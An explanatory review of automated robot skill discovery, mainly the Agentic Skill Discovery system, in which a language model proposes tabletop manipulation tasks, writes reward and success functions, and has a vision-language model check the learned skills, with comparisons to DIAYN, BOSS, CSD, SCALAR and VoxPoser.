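# Automated robot skill discovery with language models: proposing tasks, writing rewards and checking what was learned

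## What is automated skill discovery, and why involve a language model?

Automated skill discovery is a branch of robot learning in which a robot builds a repertoire of behaviours without a person specifying each one. Someone supplies the robot, usually in simulation, and a scene. Software then chooses what to practise, runs the practice and stores the results that pass some test. In the 2010s, researchers did this with purely mathematical objectives that reward a robot for behaving in ways that differ from one another. More recent systems use a large language model for part of the work. This is a neural network trained on a large amount of text that takes text as input and produces text, including program code.

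In *Agentic Skill Discovery* (ASD), Zhao, Weber and Wermter (2024) gave nearly all of this work to a language model, which invents the tasks and writes the code that trains and tests the robot on them. The journal version, *Agentic skill discovery*, appeared in *Robotics and Autonomous Systems* in February 2026. They criticize older techniques for exploring exhaustively and say that these "often yield non-meaningful behaviors". This criticism is fairly precise, but seeing why requires some knowledge of reinforcement learning.

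### A robot arm at a table

The ASD test scene illustrates the basic terms. It simulates a Franka Emika Panda, an arm with seven joints and a two-finger gripper, at a table with several objects and a drawer that opens. The simulation advances in small time steps. The *state* at each step is the list of numbers that describes the scene: the joint angles, the gripper position, the position of each object and how far the drawer is open. An *action* is the set of commands sent to the motors for that step. The *policy* is the trained controller, typically a neural network, that maps what the robot senses to its next action.

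Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error. After each action the robot receives a number, the *reward*, from a *reward function*. For picking up a cube, the reward function might be a few lines of code that pay more the closer the gripper comes to the cube, and more again as the cube rises. Training does not maximise the next reward alone. It maximises the *return*, which *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines as the discounted sum of future rewards:

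Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ·rₜ₊₂ + γ²·rₜ₊₃ + …

Here γ, the discount rate, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much a later reward counts now. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 a hundred steps ahead is worth about 0.37. So a policy can give up some early reward, for instance by swinging wide around an obstacle, if a grasp follows. Because both the scene and the policy involve randomness, training maximises the expected return, which is the average over many attempts.

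A *success function* checks only whether the robot has done the task. For the cube, it might check whether the cube is at least ten centimetres above the table. The reward function has to guide a robot that cannot do the task yet, so it usually rewards partial progress. A robot that hovers beside the cube for a whole episode can therefore collect a good deal of reward and still fail.

*A Survey of Robot-Learning Techniques* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) counts at least five senses of the word *skill* in the literature, from a numbered setting of a neural network to a product in an online shop. In ASD, a skill is a task described in words, such as lifting the cube, together with one or more policies that the system has accepted as performing it. The accepted skills make up the *skill library*.

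A person usually writes the reward function and the success function for each task. This is slow and scales badly to a robot that should perform hundreds of tasks. Skill discovery began as an attempt to avoid writing these functions by hand.

### Discovery by telling skills apart

*Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) proposed DIAYN, the best-known method that doesn't use a language model. It needs no task or reward function from a person. At the start of each episode, the program draws a random number z, say from 1 to 10. The policy receives z along with the state and keeps the same z until the episode ends. It learns a separate behaviour for each value of z, which DIAYN calls a skill. A second network, the discriminator, takes in each state the robot visits and outputs a probability for each of the ten numbers. The policy earns reward when the discriminator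 gives the correct number a high probability, and the discriminator trains on the same episodes to identify the number more accurately. Both networks therefore do better when skill 4, for example, leads to different states from skill 7.

Behind this stands an objective from information theory, the mutual information between states S and skills Z:

I(S;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the skill before anyone looks at the robot, and DIAYN fixes it at its maximum by drawing all skills equally often. H(Z|S) is the uncertainty that remains after a look at the state. Maximising the difference therefore means making the skill easy to infer from where the robot is. The true probability of a skill given a state is too costly to compute, so the discriminator's estimate q(z|s) stands in for it, which yields a lower bound on the mutual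 information. The reward at each step is then

r = log q(z|s) − log p(z)

where p(z) is the chance of drawing skill z in the first place and the logarithms are natural ones.

With ten skills, p(z) is 0.1. Suppose the arm is running skill 4 and the discriminator gives that skill a probability of 90%. The reward is ln 0.9 − ln 0.1 = ln 9, or about 2.2. If the discriminator gave every skill 10%, the reward would be zero, and if it gave skill 4 100%, the reward would be ln 10, or about 2.3. The second term never changes, but Eysenbach and colleagues kept it because it makes the reward positive whenever the discriminator does better than chance. Without it, the reward would be negative at every step, and the best policy would be to end the episode as soon as possible.

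Suppose skill 4 is a twitch that moves the elbow out by five degrees and holds it there. The state includes the joint angles, and no other skill holds the elbow at that angle, so the discriminator assigns skill 4 a probability of 90% and the reward is 2.2 a step. Suppose skill 7 closes the gripper on the cube and lifts it. No other skill does that either, so the discriminator's probability is again 90% and the reward is the same. The reward depends on how recognisable a skill is, regardless of whether it involves the cube or how large the movement is. The twitch therefore earns as much as the grasp, and it is far easier to learn.

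The behaviour is "non-meaningful" because it does nothing that a person would ask for or that a later task could build on, even though it is consistent and distinct from the others and so fully satisfies the objective. A non-meaningful behaviour doesn't have to look random or broken.

Eysenbach and colleagues noted that a slight difference in states is enough to make two skills distinguishable without making them meaningfully diverse. They added a term that rewards each skill for acting as randomly as it can while remaining identifiable. Randomness makes similar movements harder to tell apart, so this should push the skills towards more distinct behaviour. In simulation, a two-legged "half cheetah" learned to run forwards and backwards and to flip, and a one-legged hopper learned to hop and dive. On several standard tests, one of the skills solved the task although the robot had never received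 that task's reward.

Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, ran a variant of DIAYN on a four-legged "ant" and got only static poses, whereas the original experiments had produced jumping and walking along curves. Their explanation is that mutual information does not change under any invertible rescaling of the states, so shrinking every movement a thousandfold leaves the objective unchanged. Training then settles on whichever of the equally good solutions is easiest to reach, usually a static one. They proposed rewarding the distance a skill covers as well as its direction. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, later measured that distance as the smallest number of time steps needed to get from one state to another, and obtained varied locomotion from camera images alone.

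Rewarding distance helps a robot that has to travel, but it is less useful for an arm bolted to a table, which can cover plenty of distance by waving around. Park, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, tested this on a simulated arm with a single object to push, slide or pick up. DIAYN and the 2022 distance method both learned to move the arm through many positions but not to manipulate the object. Earlier work had avoided this problem by showing the discriminator only the object's coordinates, which works but requires a person to decide in advance what matters.

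Their own method, CSD, needs no such hint. It gives a higher reward for changes in the scene that the current skills rarely bring about, so the reward for a movement falls once the robot has mastered it. In a simulated kitchen with 13 tasks, the robot first learned to manipulate the sliding cabinet, then moved on to the kettle and the microwave as the reward for the cabinet declined. Given sixteen skills to learn, it managed ten of the 13 tasks on average, compared with four for DIAYN and two for the 2022 method. This count is generous, because a task qualified with one success in fifty tries, but the result does rule out the strong claim that only a language model can get a robot arm to handle objects. However, CSD rewards difficulty, so it has no way to favor opening a microwave over flicking a mug off the counter in a particular direction, which is also hard at first.

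The problem does not shrink as robots become more capable. Rho, Trinh and colleagues, in *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025), point out that the space to explore grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in which a body can move, while the set of meaningful skills stays limited. Luan, Mu and colleagues, in *COLLIE* (2026), still described useless or harmful skills as a frequent outcome of unguided discovery. The proposed solutions all bring human preferences back in. Rho and colleagues use recorded reference motions, and Luan and colleagues ask people to label short stretches of behaviour as good, neutral or bad. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) has the robot play against itself under the rules of simple games. Language is another way to bring those preferences in, and it is attractive because the model already contains the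 human knowledge, so nobody has to record, label or design anything for the particular robot.

### Chaining what the robot already knows

Another way to avoid meaningless behaviour is to combine skills that people have already vetted. *Bootstrap Your Own Skills* (BOSS; Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is the clearest example. The robot begins with a library of short skills learned from human demonstrations, such as picking up a mug or turning on a lamp. It carries out one that looks feasible from its current state. If that works, a language model is given the list of known skills and the steps so far, and suggests what should come next. The robot earns a reward of 1 for each skill it completes along the chain, trains on the experience, and adds the whole chain to the library under a name the language model generates.

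BOSS uses a language model to choose the next skill from a list. This helps a lot because twenty skills can form 20⁵ = 3.2 million chains of five, and very few of those are sensible housework. Zhang and colleagues compared BOSS with a version that picked the next skill at random. The random version built up its library faster but did worse on the test tasks in a household simulator, with an average score of 0.43 against 0.57 for BOSS. Many of the random version's chains were repetitive or pointless, so the number of skills is a poor measure of discovery.

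Practising the transitions between skills also helped. A rival method that refined each skill separately in the new rooms, then followed a language model's plan, matched BOSS's average score for subtasks but did not complete any full task. BOSS succeeded 57% as often as a robot trained directly on the test tasks. The gains were smaller on a real arm, where BOSS succeeded on 15% of four-step tasks, compared with none for a planning method without practice, and had no advantage on two-step tasks.

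The starting library limits this approach. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that everything BOSS learns is a combination of skills it had at the outset. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robot that can only push. A sequence of pushes can clear a table, line up cubes or shut a drawer, but it can't produce a grasp, because no push closes two fingers around a cube and takes its weight. Someone has to supply the grasp with demonstrations or a reward function. BOSS's household experiments used 73,000 demonstrations of basic skills.

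### What a language model adds, and what it leaves open

DIAYN can start without any skills, but it has no way to tell which behaviors are useful. BOSS chooses sensible tasks but is limited to combining the skills it starts with. To learn a useful skill such as grasping from scratch, a system needs a way to judge which tasks matter and a way to turn a new task into training, and a language model can provide both.

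A language model's sense of what matters comes from its training text. *OMNI* (2023), a system for choosing what a learning program should practise next, is based on the observation that "interesting" and "worthwhile" are very hard to define in a formula, but a model trained on a large amount of human writing has absorbed a working notion of them. If such a model is told that there is an arm, a table, some cubes and a drawer, it will suggest picking up a cube or opening the drawer, and is unlikely to suggest holding the elbow five degrees out. Given the names of the variables that describe the scene, a language model can also write code for a reward function for the task it proposed. Ordinary reinforcement learning then uses that reward to train a policy from scratch, so the policy isn't limited to combinations of old skills.

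When a language model invents a task, it has no ready-made measure of success, a problem that the older methods did not have. DIAYN has no tasks, so it has no success or failure to measure. BOSS needs a success detector for each of its basic skills, but people provide those beforehand, and a chain of skills succeeds when each skill in it does. Earlier systems in which language models wrote reward functions worked on tasks that people had set, with a measure of success already in place. But if a language model proposes putting the cube in the drawer, nobody has decided whether the cube must be fully inside, whether the gripper must have let go, or whether the drawer must be shut. Asking people to decide would defeat the purpose if the aim is to spare them the work.

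ASD has the language model write the success function too. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this is awkward, because the same model acts as "player" when it writes the reward and as "referee" when it defines success. If its definition is too loose, for example because it only checks that the cube is near the drawer, a policy that pushes the cube against the drawer front will pass, and the library will list a skill that the robot does not have. Later tasks may then rely on that skill. Zhao and colleagues therefore add a vision-language model, which takes images or video together with text and answers in text, to check what the robot did before the system accepts the skill.

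## How does a robot go from no skills to a library of them?

ASD starts with an empty skill library and fills it by repeating one loop, which takes about six hours per task:

1. A language model reads a description of the scene and a list of earlier tasks, then proposes one new task.
2. It writes three success functions for the task. These stay fixed from then on.
3. For each success function it writes three reward functions, and reinforcement learning trains one policy with each.
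4. For each success function, the program keeps the reward function whose policy succeeded most often. A vision-language model checks what that policy did.
5. The language model receives the results and writes new reward functions. Steps 3 and 4 run three times in all.
6. Policies that pass both checks go into the library under the task's name. If there are none, the task joins a pool of failures. Both lists go into the prompt for the next proposal.

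Zhao and colleagues first described this loop in a May 2024 preprint. Their August 2024 revision added two experiments, one on reusing old code and one on replacing reinforcement learning with another method. Zhao's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Environment Exploration and Autonomous Adaptation in Embodied Agents*, repeats the August set-up and counts, and adds pseudo-code and a fuller account of several design choices. The abstract of the 2026 journal article by Zhao and colleagues describes the same loop.

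### What goes into the prompt

The scene is a table in Isaac Sim, NVIDIA's robot simulator. Two cubes, called A and B, and a plate lie at random positions in front of the Franka arm. The scene also has a drawer, which starts closed, and a coloured marker that shows a target position but is not a physical object.

The language model that proposes the tasks works from a text prompt, with no picture of the setup. The prompt contains the Python code that reads out the state of the simulation, with variables such as `cube_a_position`, `gripper_open_distance` and `drawer_handle_position`, and comments describing the starting state. ASD takes the idea of including this code from Eureka, an earlier system that uses a language model to write reward functions for tasks defined by people. The prompt also gives the type of arm and its number of joints. Zhao and colleagues used OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo,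 released in 2023, because it programmed well at an acceptable price.

The prompt then requires tasks to be meaningful, simple, varied and independent of each other, and each should add a little to what the robot can do. Success must be measurable from the variables in the code. Each task should involve few objects, and the model should ignore collisions because the simulation can't report them. Another rule forbids goals that mention joint positions, which excludes DIAYN's elbow twitch from the start. Because of these rules, some of the good sense in ASD's proposals comes from the people who wrote the prompt.

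Finally, the prompt lists every earlier task with its status: to do, doing, completed or failed. The model proposes tasks one at a time so that it can use these results. Nobody can tell beforehand which tasks the robot will learn, since that depends on the scene, the reward code and a good deal of luck. The failed tasks give the model some idea of what is too hard, and the completed ones show which skills it can build on.

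ASD begins with zero skills, meaning no policy exists yet, but people have already built the simulated table, written code that reports the exact coordinates of every object, and chosen the training algorithm and its settings. Zhao and colleagues also concede that someone has to weed out proposals that make no sense, such as closing a drawer that is already closed.

### Two kinds of code for one task

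The fourth proposal, "Pick up the cube A", shows how the loop handles an ordinary task. The language model first writes three success functions, short pieces of Python that run after every time step. It samples them at a temperature of 1, which lets its output vary between attempts, so if one function has a mistake, the other two may still be sound. Zhao and colleagues print two example functions for this task, a correct one that led to the desired skill and a faulty one that led the system to accept a wrong behaviour.

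The three success functions stay fixed while the reward functions change. Zhao and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem because the search for a good reward function needs a reliable measure of success, but nobody can verify the success function before a robot has learned something. If both changed at once, a new reward function might score higher only because its success test had become easier. Keeping the test fixed makes the comparison fair, but any error in the test remains until the end. The design depends on Zhao and colleagues' stated hypothesis that code that recognises success is much easier to write than code that leads a robot to it. This is plausible for lifting a cube, but less obvious for a task like pushing a drawer "partially" open, where the difficulty lies in defining what counts as success.

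The success function is also used during training. It can end an episode once the robot has succeeded, and it adds a bonus to the reward when it returns yes. This bonus has a weight of 30 in the prompt's example. So a loose success function first trains the policy towards the wrong behaviour and then ranks that policy highly.

Next come the reward functions. The prompt asks for several small terms, which the program multiplies by weights and adds up. An early version for cube A had two terms:

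r = (1 − tanh(d / 0.1)) + 10·[h > 0.06]

Here d is the distance from the gripper to the cube and h is the height of the cube, both in metres. The square bracket equals 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards the robot for moving the gripper towards the cube. It rises from close to zero at 30 centimetres to about 0.24 at 10 centimetres and 0.80 at two. The second term adds 10 at every step in which the cube is more than six centimetres up.

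There is a gap between the two terms. Once the gripper has reached the cube, closing the fingers earns nothing until the cube has actually risen, so the robot has to stumble on the grasp by chance. A later version of the reward function fills the gap with a third term:

8·[d < 0.02]·(0.15 − g)

where g is the opening of the gripper. The term applies only within two centimetres of the cube, and it grows as the fingers close. If they go from eight centimetres apart to five, it rises from 0.56 to 0.80. Lifting still pays far more, so there is no reason for the robot to stop at squeezing. Zhao and colleagues note that the model improves its reward functions in this way "though not always".

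Much of the code that a language model writes does not run, for example because it tries to load a missing Python module. Eureka sends such code to the simulator and returns the error message to the model at the end of the round. ASD checks the syntax first and has the model rewrite the function until it passes, which saves the time of starting a simulation that would fail. In the worst example that Zhao and colleagues show, a newer model, GPT-4o, was asked for code to put cube A into the drawer. It began sensibly but then produced about 500 more lines of gibberish. They recommend running generated code in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer where it can do no harm.

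The check does not catch errors that appear only when the code runs, such as lists of numbers with mismatched shapes. In the August 2024 reports on each task, most rounds have no syntax errors, but runtime errors are common. For picking up the plate, they stopped 83% of the training runs in each of the three generations. ASD still learned the skill because it samples many functions, which makes up for the model often getting them wrong. In every generation, one policy finished training and passed both checks, and a person who reviewed these three policies confirmed them all.

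### Training and selection

Each generation has three success functions with three reward functions each, which makes nine training runs per generation and 27 over three generations. Every run uses PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with the same settings for every task. The simulator runs 4,096 copies of the table in parallel. An episode lasts at most 250 time steps, so one round of full episodes across all copies gives the robot about a million steps of practice. Each run lasts 2,000 episodes.

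Zhao and colleagues report that each task took about six hours on six GTX 1080 Ti graphics cards, a consumer model from 2017. That is 36 hours of computing on a single card, or 80 minutes for each of the 27 runs. One pass through 24 tasks takes about six days. This is little computing by the standards of robot learning, which explains why ASD can discard most of its policies.

After each generation, the program compares the three policies trained under the same success function and keeps the one with the highest success rate, together with its reward function. In the pseudo-code in Zhao's thesis, this policy counts as successful if it has any success rate above zero. GPT-4V, a vision-language model from OpenAI, then looks at images of what each successful policy did and answers "success" or "fail". ASD never re-examines policies that failed the success function.

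The language model then gets a report with the success rate, episode length and value of each reward term at intervals during training, along with GPT-4V's description of the behaviour. A reward term that stayed at zero throughout suggests that the robot never got far enough to earn it. The model uses the report to write the next three reward functions. The thesis's pseudo-code for ASD appears to run the visual check after the last generation, but in the text and the results of both 2024 preprints it runs in every generation.

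In the August reports for cube A, seven of the nine first-generation runs succeeded at least once, as judged by their own success functions. All nine did in the second and third generations. The average success rate fell from 0.42 to 0.36 to 0.32, so revising the reward functions made a run more likely to succeed at least once but did not make the robot more reliable. Three policies survived each generation, one per success function, for a total of nine. GPT-4V accepted five and rejected four. Zhao and colleagues also inspected the policies and found that four of the five accepted ones picked up the cube, while none of the rejected ones did.

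All five policies went into the library under "Pick up the cube A", including the false one. Zhao and colleagues call them *options*, and ASD stores each trained network with the reward and success functions that produced it. The idea is that several ways of doing the same thing are more robust than one. Zhao and colleagues leave it to later work to determine how a robot should choose among the options or merge them into a single reliable skill.

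The ASD run ended after 24 proposals. For 17 of them, the library ended up with at least one policy that a person confirmed. The May preprint classed 23 of the 24 proposals as learnable, and the August revision lowered this to 22 because it also ruled out swapping the two cubes without grasping them. By the revised count, ASD failed to learn five learnable tasks. All five involve bringing two objects into some relation, such as putting cube A into the drawer or stacking it on cube B. The only task of this type that ASD learned was pushing the cubes close to each other, and a person confirmed just one of the 33 policies that had passed a success function for it.

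The library is also less varied than its size suggests. Leaving aside the drawer that was already closed, ASD accepted 116 policies, and 56 of them are for two tasks in which the gripper only moves through the air to a given place. This is partly because Zhao and colleagues ran the loop three times for the later tasks. It is also to be expected when a system keeps every policy that passes, since policies for easy tasks pass more often.

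### Reusing code that worked

The August revision added a way to learn from earlier tasks. Before the language model writes functions for a new task, the program looks up similar skills in the library and copies their success and reward functions into the prompt. Zhao and colleagues call this skill-RAG. It is a form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means giving a language model relevant documents along with a question.

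Zhao's thesis explains why showing the language model earlier reward functions should do more than save the work of writing code. The code that the language model reads leaves out some facts about the scene. For example, the drawer slides ten centimetres along one particular axis, but this information is in the drawer's 3D model. A reward function that has already worked for training the robot to open the drawer rewards moving the handle in the right direction, so the language model can get that direction from the function without having seen the drawer.

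To test the idea, Zhao and colleagues had ASD relearn each skill and stop at the first policy that passed both checks. They counted how many calls to GPT models this took with retrieval and without, and divided the first number by the second. A ratio of 0.25 means retrieval cut the calls to a quarter, and a ratio above 1 means retrieval increased them. The table gives the ratios for the 17 learned tasks. The last column is from a separate experiment with VoxPoser, a system that controls a robot without training it.

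| Task | Calls with retrieval ÷ without | VoxPoser succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Reach cube A | 1.00 | yes |
| Reach cube B | 0.21 | yes |
| Reach the plate | 0.22 | yes |
| Pick up cube A | 0.98 | no |
| Pick up cube B | 0.30 | no |
| Slide cube A to a target position | 1.20 | no |
| Open the drawer | 0.88 | no |
| Pick up the plate | 0.66 | no |
| Place the plate on a target position | 0.88 | no |
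| Open and close the gripper | 1.20 | yes |
| Slide cube B to the table edge | 0.83 | no |
| Align the gripper with the drawer handle | 0.76 | yes |
| Move the gripper above cube B without touching it | 0.44 | yes |
| Push the drawer to a partly open position | 0.88 | no |
| Move the gripper over cube A | 0.21 | no |
| Push the two cubes together | 0.32 | no |
| Move to a target position without touching anything | 0.18 | yes |

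Retrieval cut the calls by more than half for seven tasks, but the median task still needed 76% of the calls and three tasks saw no saving, so the results were less consistent than Zhao and colleagues suggest when they describe the savings as dramatic. The savings seem to depend largely on whether the library already held code for a similar task. Reaching cube A came first, when there was presumably nothing to retrieve. Reaching cube B came next and needed a fifth of the calls, because the model could copy the code for cube A and change one letter. Similarly, retrieval saved hardly any calls for picking up cube A but 70% for cube B. Opening and closing the gripper resembles no other task on the list, and retrieval slightly increased the calls it needed. Sliding is an exception, since having learned to slide cube A saved only 17% of the calls for cube B.

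So retrieval helps most when the new task is nearly a copy of an old one, which is also when learning it adds least to the library. The individual ratios are also rough, because the language model's output varies at random and a ratio of 1.20 could mean as little as six calls against five. In the thesis, Zhao's version of the table uses 0.00 to mark tasks that ASD never learned, although elsewhere in the column a smaller number is better.

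Retrieval can also spread a mistake from one success function to others. The functions it copies have passed ASD's own checks, but those checks sometimes accept a policy that does not do its task.

### Learning a missing step on demand

Every ordinary training run starts with the table reset, the gripper empty and the drawer shut. This makes some skills impossible to practise, such as putting down a cube, because the robot has to be holding one first.

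The best policies for stacking picked up cube A and held it in the air but didn't place it on cube B, although a reward function could in principle lead the robot through the whole sequence. According to the August reports, 55 stacking policies passed a success function over three runs of the loop. GPT-4V accepted four of these, and a person confirmed none. Zhao and colleagues then gave the task a more detailed wording, "Pick up cube A, place onto cube B to make a stack". This time 15 policies passed a success function and GPT-4V accepted three, but again none had actually stacked the cubes. Putting the cube into the drawer also produced no real successes, with either the short or the detailed wording.

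If new training started from where each skill in the library ended, the number of possible sequences would grow very quickly, as it did for BOSS, so ASD works backwards from a goal. It takes a hard task, which Zhao and colleagues call a *quest*, either from a person or from the pool of failures. The language model splits the quest into steps. If the library has a skill for a step, the robot uses that skill. If not, ASD runs its whole loop for that step alone, with new success and reward functions, and adds the result to the library.

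Two details make this work. The first is where training starts. If the missing skill is step i of the plan, its episodes begin in the states where step i−1 ended:

s₀ⁱ = s_Tⁱ⁻¹

where s₀ is the first state of an episode and s_T the last. For stacking, each episode therefore begins with cube A already in the gripper. The prompt lists the skills that the robot has just carried out, so the language model knows this when it writes the reward.

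The second detail is that the new policy starts as a copy of the previous one:

πⁱ ← πⁱ⁻¹

The symbol π stands for the policy, and the arrow means that training begins with a copy of the original policy's network weights. A network normally starts with random weights, which make the arm jerk about, so the robot would drop the cube before learning anything about placing it. The copied policy can already hold the cube, and training changes it gradually. The original stays frozen in the library, so learning to place a cube does not spoil the ability to pick one up.

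This method trains the placing policy only on the states in which one particular pick-up policy leaves the cube. The placing policy may not work if the robot uses another of the stored options, which might grip the cube at a different angle.

The August preprint and the thesis report two quests, and both begin by replaying the skill of picking up cube A. For putting the cube on the plate, GPT-4V accepted three of the six policies that passed a success function, and a person confirmed all three. For stacking, it accepted two of 24 such policies, and a person confirmed one of them. One policy is an improvement on none out of 55, but it is weak evidence of a general ability to solve long tasks.

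Even this one success may depend on what counts as a stack. In the May 2024 preprint, Zhao and colleagues put a question mark next to the stacking result. They explained in a footnote that the robot had positioned one cube precisely above the other but had not released it, so even a human observer could not tell whether the task was done. In later versions, they count one confirmed policy and omit the footnote.

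### Does the robot need to train at all?

The August revision tests whether the robot could do without reinforcement learning, the slow part of ASD, by using VoxPoser, a 2023 system that also turns instructions into movement. VoxPoser uses a language model and a vision-language model to build a three-dimensional map of the space around the robot, marking where the gripper should go and what it should avoid. A planning program then computes a path through the map. The robot learns nothing in this process, so if the map is wrong, it cannot discover a better approach by trial and error.

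Zhao and colleagues gave VoxPoser the same tasks. It succeeded at seven of the 17 that reinforcement learning had solved and at none of the others. Eight of the 17 only require the gripper to move somewhere or to open and close, and VoxPoser succeeded at seven of these. It failed all nine that require the robot to move an object.

This shows that training was worthwhile on this table, but it reveals little about how good VoxPoser is. VoxPoser normally relies on people to define useful reference points in the scene and some basic movements. Zhao and colleagues supplied only a few simple movement examples because ASD is supposed to need little human help. Zhao acknowledges in the thesis that VoxPoser is designed for control, not for discovering skills. The effort was also uneven, since ASD could use up to 27 training runs and hours of practice for each task.

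In the comparison, a tick means a success rate of at least 90%, and reinforcement learning gets one for picking up cube A. But in the same preprint's detailed report on that task, the surviving policies succeed about a third of the time on average, as judged by their own success functions. The two figures must use different measures, or the tick may refer to the best single policy.

A comparison with older methods that explore without a language model would have been more informative. Zhao and colleagues left these out because they produce skills with no clear meaning. That is true of DIAYN but less so of CSD, which learned to handle objects in its simulated kitchen. Running CSD on ASD's table would have shown how many of the nine object-moving skills a robot can find without a language model to suggest them.

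## What tasks do language models propose, and are they worth learning?

ASD trains for about six hours on each task, so a poor proposal wastes hours of training. A good one has to meet four conditions. The task must be possible from the state in which practice starts. It must add something the library lacks. The robot must be able to learn it with its present abilities and training time. And the skill should be useful later, to a person or as a step towards other skills.

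A proposal can fail on any one of these conditions. ASD's robot could not learn to stack two cubes in one go, although the task is possible, new and useful. Moving the gripper over cube A is easy, but adds little for a robot that can already reach it. ASD's 24 proposals show how well a 2023 language model could meet these conditions.

### What ASD's language model came up with

The first ten proposals involve one object at a time: reaching the cubes and the plate, picking them up, sliding a cube, moving the drawer. The seven tasks that involve two objects together all come later, with putting a cube into the drawer and stacking the cubes last. Zhao and colleagues note this growth in complexity, but it isn't steady. Proposals 13 (opening and closing the gripper) and 22 (moving to a target position without touching anything) are both easier than proposal 4, picking up a cube.

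The growth also matters less than it seems because, outside the quests, ASD trains every new policy from random weights, even as the tasks get harder. A robot that has learned to pick up cube A starts from scratch when it practises stacking. Earlier skills can help only through the code that retrieval copies into the prompt.

Number 10, "Close the drawer", fails the first condition because the drawer starts closed. Its policies still had an average success rate of 99% by their own success functions, presumably because a closed drawer passes the test before the robot has moved. GPT-4V then accepted three of the nine surviving policies. Unless a person intervenes, the task is recorded as completed, and later proposals can build on a skill that the robot has never practised. Zhao and colleagues think the language model misread the starting state, and suggest that images of the scene might help.

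"Swap positions of cube A and cube B without grasping" has a different problem. The state variables show where the cubes end up, but the simulation does not report contact, so it is hard to guarantee that the robot did not grasp a cube on the way. Zhao and colleagues rule out the task for this reason. But five other proposals also include a "without" condition, such as hovering above cube B "without touching it" or sliding it "without toppling it". Some of these conditions are easy to check, such as leaving the drawer where it is, but touching is not, even though the prompt required measurable success.

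Zhao and colleagues also found several near-duplicates with different wording. "Reach cube A" and "Move end-effector over cube A" look like one such pair. In addition, the tasks have no parameters, so reaching cube A, cube B and the plate count as three skills where a programmer would write one function and pass it the name of the object. The 17 skills that ASD learned come down to about six kinds of movement:

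| Kind of movement | Skills learned |
|---|---|
| Moving the gripper to a place | 7 |
| Picking something up | 3 |
| Sliding or pushing a cube | 3 |
| Moving the drawer | 2 |
| Putting the plate down at a target | 1 |
| Opening and closing the gripper | 1 |

ASD's success rate depends on whether unlearnable proposals are counted. It learned 17 tasks, which is 77% of the 22 learnable proposals and 71% of all 24. Zhao and colleagues report 17 of 23 despite counting 22 learnable proposals, and the 23 is probably left over from the May preprint. The 71% figure is the better measure of the whole system, since proposing a task that nobody can train or check is also a mistake.

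### Stating what a task needs

The drawer error would be easier to catch if each proposal listed its requirements. In *SCALAR*, Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model list them for skills in Craftax, a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. The model reads the game's manual and proposes skills. For each skill, it states the preconditions that must hold before the skill starts and the effects, which include both what the skill achieves and what it uses up. Making an iron pickaxe, for example, requires a table, a furnace, a stone pickaxe and some wood, coal and iron.

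The program then discards a skill as infeasible if no chain of already approved skills leads to its preconditions, and as redundant if existing skills already achieve its effects. When the goal was to collect a diamond, eight of twelve proposals passed both filters. Before training on a skill begins, a planning program runs earlier skills to bring about its preconditions.

A drawer has to be open before a robot can practise closing it. ASD had already learned to open the drawer, as task 7, so a planner of this kind could have opened it first and started the practice from there. The proposed task was sensible, but the starting state was wrong. ASD can also arrange such a start, but only for quests, which come from a pool of failed tasks. Closing the drawer had "succeeded", so it would not have been in that pool.

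The stated requirements are guesses and are often inaccurate. For the diamond, the language model's plan listed 19 wood, 11 stone and 3 iron, when 9, 5 and 1 were enough. SCALAR therefore gives the model records of the first successful attempts and has it correct the numbers. With these corrections, the player collected a diamond in 88.2% of episodes, compared with 67.3% without them and 46.9% for the best ordinary reinforcement learning method. In another test, Zabounidis and colleagues secretly increased the wood needed for a crafting table from two to three. Success fell to 0.7% with the old requirements and recovered to 86.7% after the model was given records of what successful players collected.

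All of this depends on a vocabulary of facts that people define in advance. In ASD's tabletop setup, that vocabulary could include "the drawer is open", but it could include "the robot has not touched the cube" only if someone added contact sensing.

Another way to avoid a mismatch is to generate the scene along with the task. RoboGen, which Jena and colleagues group with systems that write rewards and training sequences, does this in simulation, so a proposal to close a drawer can come with an open drawer. This works well for producing varied training data, but it is less useful for finding out what a robot can learn at one particular table.

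### Predicting what the robot can learn now

Voyager, a 2023 system that plays the video game Minecraft, is an early example of a language model choosing its own tasks. *SoK* (2026), a survey of skills in language-model agents, describes Voyager as proposing increasingly complex tasks, with each success at a new task yielding a candidate for its skill library. But Voyager acts by writing programs that call ready-made game commands, so it never has to learn the movements. Zabounidis and colleagues cite a measurement in which language models with such commands made complex items more than half the time, while the same approach with only low-level controls had 70% success on basic items and none on complex ones. A task that is a reasonable next step for Voyager may therefore be far too hard for a robot arm that has to learn which way to turn each joint.

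In robotics, researchers have mostly used language models to propose tasks that lead up to a goal set by a person. In *CurricuLLM*, Ryu, Liao and colleagues (2024) ask a language model for at most five tasks, the last of which is the goal itself. For a humanoid that should run on command, the model proposed learning to stay upright, then to follow commands to move slowly, then at increasing speeds up to full speed. For each task, the system samples several reward functions and trains a policy with each, and a language model picks the best policy from statistics of how each one behaved. Training on the next task starts from that policy, so the robot builds on what it has learned.

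In simulation, the humanoid missed its commanded speed by 0.46 metres per second on average. The error was 0.41 with a reward function that experts tuned by hand, and 1.13 when a language model wrote one reward function for the whole task. In tests on simpler simulated robots, Ryu and colleagues report that success depended heavily on the quality of the proposed sequence, so it varied a great deal between runs.

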